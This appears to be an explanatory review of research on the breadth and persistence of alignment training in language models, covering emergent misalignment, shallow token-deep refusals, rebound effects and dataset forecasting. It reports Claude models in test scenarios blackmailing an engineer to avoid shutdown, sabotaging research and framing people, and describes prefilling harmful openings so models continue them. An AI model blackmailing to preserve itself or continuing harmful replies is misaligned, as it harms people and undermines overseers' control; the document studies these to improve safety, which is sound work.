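A small amount of safe data sometimes seems to reverse emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The two datasets had the same 6,000 questions with different answers. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples. In some runs, the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky training.

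The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the realigned model could become misaligned again, which casts doubt on its apparent immunity. The paper is less clear about whether realignment itself became slower. Its abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the results mainly describe the return of misalignment in the third stage.

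This is an example of shortcut learning, because the safe and risky data differed both in the quality of the advice, which was the core feature, and in length, which was the shortcut. A model could learn to write long answers without learning much about safety, and the judge model might still rate those answers higher. In the third stage, the model might learn short answers as a separate style and keep its usual behaviour for questions that didn't call for that style. Rao and colleagues did not test these mechanisms, but both depend on a difference in length, which they removed by matching the lengths.

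The 40 examples may therefore have given the model much less evidence about good behaviour than we would expect from 40 examples. Their effect depends on how many of them distinguish the intended feature from the alternatives, as with the counterexamples in MNLI. A more direct test would train the model on long safe answers and short risky ones, then check how it behaves when asked for short answers to ordinary questions. If it had learned only to write long answers, its misalignment should return.

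## How far does alignment training carry over, and how long does it last?

If a few thousand examples of insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, a small amount of good training data might improve its behaviour just as widely. Developers depend on alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model safe and honest, to carry over in a similar way, because it can cover only a tiny share of the situations a model will face. Its effects also need to last, because the model often goes through further training afterwards.

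Researchers can test how deep alignment training goes by checking whether good behaviour appears in situations unlike the training data (breadth) and whether it survives later training (persistence).

Alignment training can carry over to many situations without lasting through later training, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose fine-tuning adds one small rule, "open with a refusal if the request is harmful", to a model that already recognizes harm on any subject. The rule would apply very broadly, but if it is only a wrapper around the model's existing abilities, a little more training might remove it. If a model has instead learned to behave well only in chat, later training on mathematics may not change that habit, much as a weight in the two-feature regression doesn't change when its feature never appears in the data. The good behaviour would last in chat but still be missing when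 the model works as an agent.

"Amount" here mostly means tokens of training data. In the experiments on rebound, it means update steps.

### Training on the test

In 2025, Anthropic found that the alignment training of its Claude 4 models did not carry over to some situations. When acting as an agent in fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in the alignment data, most of which was ordinary chat without tools. They think that outside the situations the data covered, the model fell back on its pretrained prior, including what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

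The researchers' first remedy was to train on cases like the test. They generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. The table gives approximate rates of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
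|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the first set of transcripts helped surprisingly little, even though each one showed the right behaviour in a similar situation. The researchers generated the replies in the next set with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and think carefully about the role of AI agents, then removed those instructions before training. These replies more often explained why the model was behaving well, and training on them worked much better.

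Training on 3 million tokens of advice data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of cases much closer to the test. In the advice data, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, without any tools.

On a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, whereas training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the blackmail tests would have thought the two models equally good. A second drawback of training on a test is therefore that the test stops being a useful warning.

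Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This is weaker evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways.

The experiments only partly separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its kind. When the researchers cut several of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each, the results were similar, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%. Within one kind of data, quantity had a small effect, as going from 29 to 85 million tokens lowered the rate from 3% to 1%. The researchers report only one size for the advice data, but they varied how they made it. In the last step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit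 its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no additional training. Most of the benefit evidently came from what the replies said about the dilemmas rather than from the dilemmas themselves.

### Documents and stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents that resembled pretraining text, and then on a small amount of general chat data. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving well. Training on both kinds lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, which are averages over three tests and start from a much lower rate.

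Training on 14 million tokens of stories alone reduced misbehaviour, even though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Larger sets of documents also gave better results, but the mixture of documents changed slightly with the size, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

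OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much weaker effect. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model. They trained one version on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, and a second on the same amount of text about AIs that choose the misaligned action. A third version got neither. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but none in safety.

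On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three versions of the model ranked in the expected order, but the gap was smaller on questions slightly less related to them. In most tests of chat behaviour, the version trained on documents about good AIs did no better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests of the models as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

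OpenAI's model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as Anthropic's 14 million tokens of stories, so a lack of data can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. The content is a more likely reason, because Anthropic's documents described the character of the particular assistant the model was going to play, while OpenAI's were about AIs in general.

The studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. OpenAI's versions clearly differed on two chat tests. The documents about good AIs did help more than those about bad AIs on the blackmail test, but they helped less on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model. In its experiment with stories, Anthropic compared training on them with training on no documents, so some of the benefit may have come from the subject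 rather than the good examples.

Persistence is harder to compare. In Anthropic's experiments, the advantage from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that was itself designed to make the model harmless. The documents therefore still helped after further alignment training, but the experiments don't show whether their effect would survive training unrelated to alignment, which is closer to what OpenAI tested.

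Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that had worked best after many attempts.

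Short, targeted training can sometimes carry over too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training runs of about 30 minutes on one GPU, each aimed at one of ten failures such as deception or sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each run was meant to fix only one failure, so this carry-over is narrower than what Kutasov and colleagues were after. The 30 minutes don't include the time spent searching for a method that worked.

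### The first few tokens of a reply

A situation can also be unlike the training data because of what the model has already written. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families with their pretrained versions, one token at a time. They used 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and calculated

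$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \Vert\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$, and $\pi$ is each model's distribution over the next token. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Alignment training had mostly changed how the models began a reply.

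This is enough to make a model look safe, because the model has already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues. Llama-2-7B without alignment training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%, and other short refusals lowered it to 5–17%. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis quite well.

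The probability of a harmful reply $h$ is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering the first factor alone. The second factor could still be 1, in which case the model would always finish a harmful reply once it had begun one.

Ordinary alignment data does little to change the second factor. People who write example replies don't start with harmful content and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one. The data therefore contains practically no examples that distinguish the shortcut "open with a refusal" from the rule "avoid harmful content throughout."

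Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. In about half of the training draws, the reply started with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then switched abruptly to a refusal. They mixed in harmless requests to keep the model useful. After this training, the model's output distribution differed from the pretrained model's much further into a harmful reply. When given the beginning of a harmful reply, the original chat model continued it in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on the length of the beginning, while the retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

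*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting preference data in stages similarly deepens alignment. The researchers measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with standard preference training and 9.0 with the staged version.

A model that continues a harmful reply may still represent it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful replies and probed the model's activations there. Harmful content was easier to detect the longer the reply had gone on, although the signal was much weaker at the reply's own tokens. This is another case of a feature being present without controlling the output. It may be why 256 examples were enough, since the model only had to learn to act on something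 it already represented.

Extending alignment to more of a response's tokens mainly helped it carry over to more situations, and only somewhat helped it last. Even a small amount of later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the model trained on recovery examples lost less of its safety behaviour than the original model did, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo that behaviour.

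The researchers also improved persistence by penalizing changes to the first five tokens of a reply during later fine-tuning. After Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to summarize dialogues, 23.4% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful without the penalty and 3.2% with it. The penalty made its summaries only slightly worse, but lowered accuracy on mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma lost little safety even after ordinary fine-tuning. The method shows that alignment can be made more persistent while staying just as shallow and narrow.

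### Drifting back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general reason for poor persistence. They argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretrained distribution when further training disturbs them, which they explain through data compression. Intuitively, if a model's weights are a compressed record of everything it has trained on, alignment data is a very small part of that record and so has only a weak influence on the model.

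Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a "rebound force" from the mathematics of a training step. In a simplified version with one token position, let $a$ be the probability that the model gives an aligned reply. Let $\tilde\pi_+$ and $\tilde\pi_-$ be its distributions over the next token in replies that turn out aligned and misaligned, and assume that the two kinds of reply use different tokens. If $p$ is the distribution in the new training data, then one step changes $a$ in proportion to

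$$a(1-a)\Big[\underbrace{-aN_+ + (1-a)N_-}_{\text{rebound}} + \underbrace{\langle \tilde\pi_+ - \tilde\pi_-,\ p\rangle}_{\text{driving force}}\Big], \qquad N_\pm = \sum_i \tilde\pi_\pm(i)^2.$$

The new data drives the change. $N_+$ measures how narrow the model's aligned replies are. It is 1 if they always use the same token and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model is aligned 90% of the time, $N_-$ is 0.1, and the new data has nothing to do with alignment, so the driving force is zero. If all its aligned replies use the same token, the rebound is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If they are split equally among ten tokens, the rebound is only $-0.08$. The model that always uses the same token for aligned replies would at first lose its alignment about 11 times as fast.

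"Rebound" is a slightly misleading name for this. If a model trains on its own outputs, the two forces cancel exactly and nothing changes, so the model doesn't drift back unless something else in the data displaces its current behaviour. The formula also doesn't include the pretrained distribution. The rebound is zero wherever $aN_+ = (1-a)N_-$, which needn't be where the model started. The formula can explain why new behaviour is easy to dislodge, but a return to the pretrained state needs another explanation, such as Ji and colleagues'.

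The factor $a(1-a)$ is close to zero when $a$ is close to 1, so a model that almost always behaves well should change slowly at first, even though the rebound term is large at that point.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory's broader predictions on small base models. They trained a model on safe answers for varying numbers of steps, then on unsafe answers. The model's safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Misaligned models lost their misalignment just as easily, after a few steps on benign data.

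The variety of the safe replies made more difference. The researchers built four sets of replies, ranging from one fixed refusal template to replies in many styles. Models trained on the more varied sets became safer in the first stage and, compared at the same level of safety, lost it more slowly in the second. This held even when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety, which should have little effect on safety by themselves.

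Models that had lost their safe behaviour recovered it faster if their original safety training had lasted longer. The researchers tested this by retraining models on safe answers, starting from checkpoints with about the same measured safety. The effect works in both directions, so a model that seems cured of emergent misalignment can become misaligned faster than one that never had it. As with Jain and colleagues' story-writing models, behaviour alone doesn't show what a model can quickly relearn.

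These experiments are consistent with the theory but don't measure the forces, which take too much compute to calculate in a real language model. The theory also assumes supervised fine-tuning on limited data. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

### Too little data or too uniform?

Alignment may be shallow because the alignment data is too small compared with pretraining, or because it is too uniform to rule out a shortcut. A larger sample from a varied source can fix both problems at once, as MNLI did by supplying a few hundred counterexamples to the overlap rule. Separating the two explanations requires changing the variety of the data while keeping its amount about the same, or the reverse.

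The evidence strongly suggests that the uniformity of alignment data, rather than a shortage of it, limits how many tokens deep alignment goes. Ordinary alignment data contains almost no replies that start harmfully and then recover, so ten times as much of it would still contain almost none. Llama-2-7B-Chat had already been through more rigorous alignment training than most open models, yet training on just 256 examples of such replies made its alignment deeper. The main comparison was with a model that had no further training, so it doesn't by itself rule out that 256 more ordinary refusals would have helped. But that would be surprising, given how many the model had already been trained on.

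The comparison of rewritten and unrewritten advice points the same way on breadth, although it concerns the quality of the replies more than their variety. Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues tests variety more directly. During reinforcement learning on harmful requests, they kept the users' messages the same but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the training environments. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster over the same number of training steps. The gain was small, but we would expect it if the original data had allowed the model to learn "behave well in plain chat".

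How long alignment training lasts is less settled. Huang and colleagues' comparison of templates suggests that more varied refusals last longer, and their comparison of training lengths is evidence against the idea that a model simply needs more steps. But training for more steps doesn't add distinct examples, so a larger set of equally uniform refusals might still last longer, as Ji and colleagues' explanation predicts.

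Research on harmful data is a useful check because it compares many more datasets of the same size. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a dataset whether fine-tuning on it would increase any of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, across 17 models. Ten of their datasets each contained 1,000 subtly flawed answers, and six each contained 1,000 good ones. The dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model or the kind of misbehaviour did.

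Their best forecaster used an AI agent to read each dataset and rate how coherently it pushed towards each kind of misbehaviour. A dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds that increased. The full forecaster, which also used information about the model and the misbehaviour, ranked a case where misbehaviour increased above one where it didn't about 80% of the time. The content of 1,000 examples can therefore be used to predict fairly well how far their effect will spread.

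These results come from multiple-choice questions and may not carry over fully to open conversation. When the researchers used the forecaster's signals to remove suspect examples from a real chat dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in an audit of their conversations they showed little advantage over models trained on all the data.
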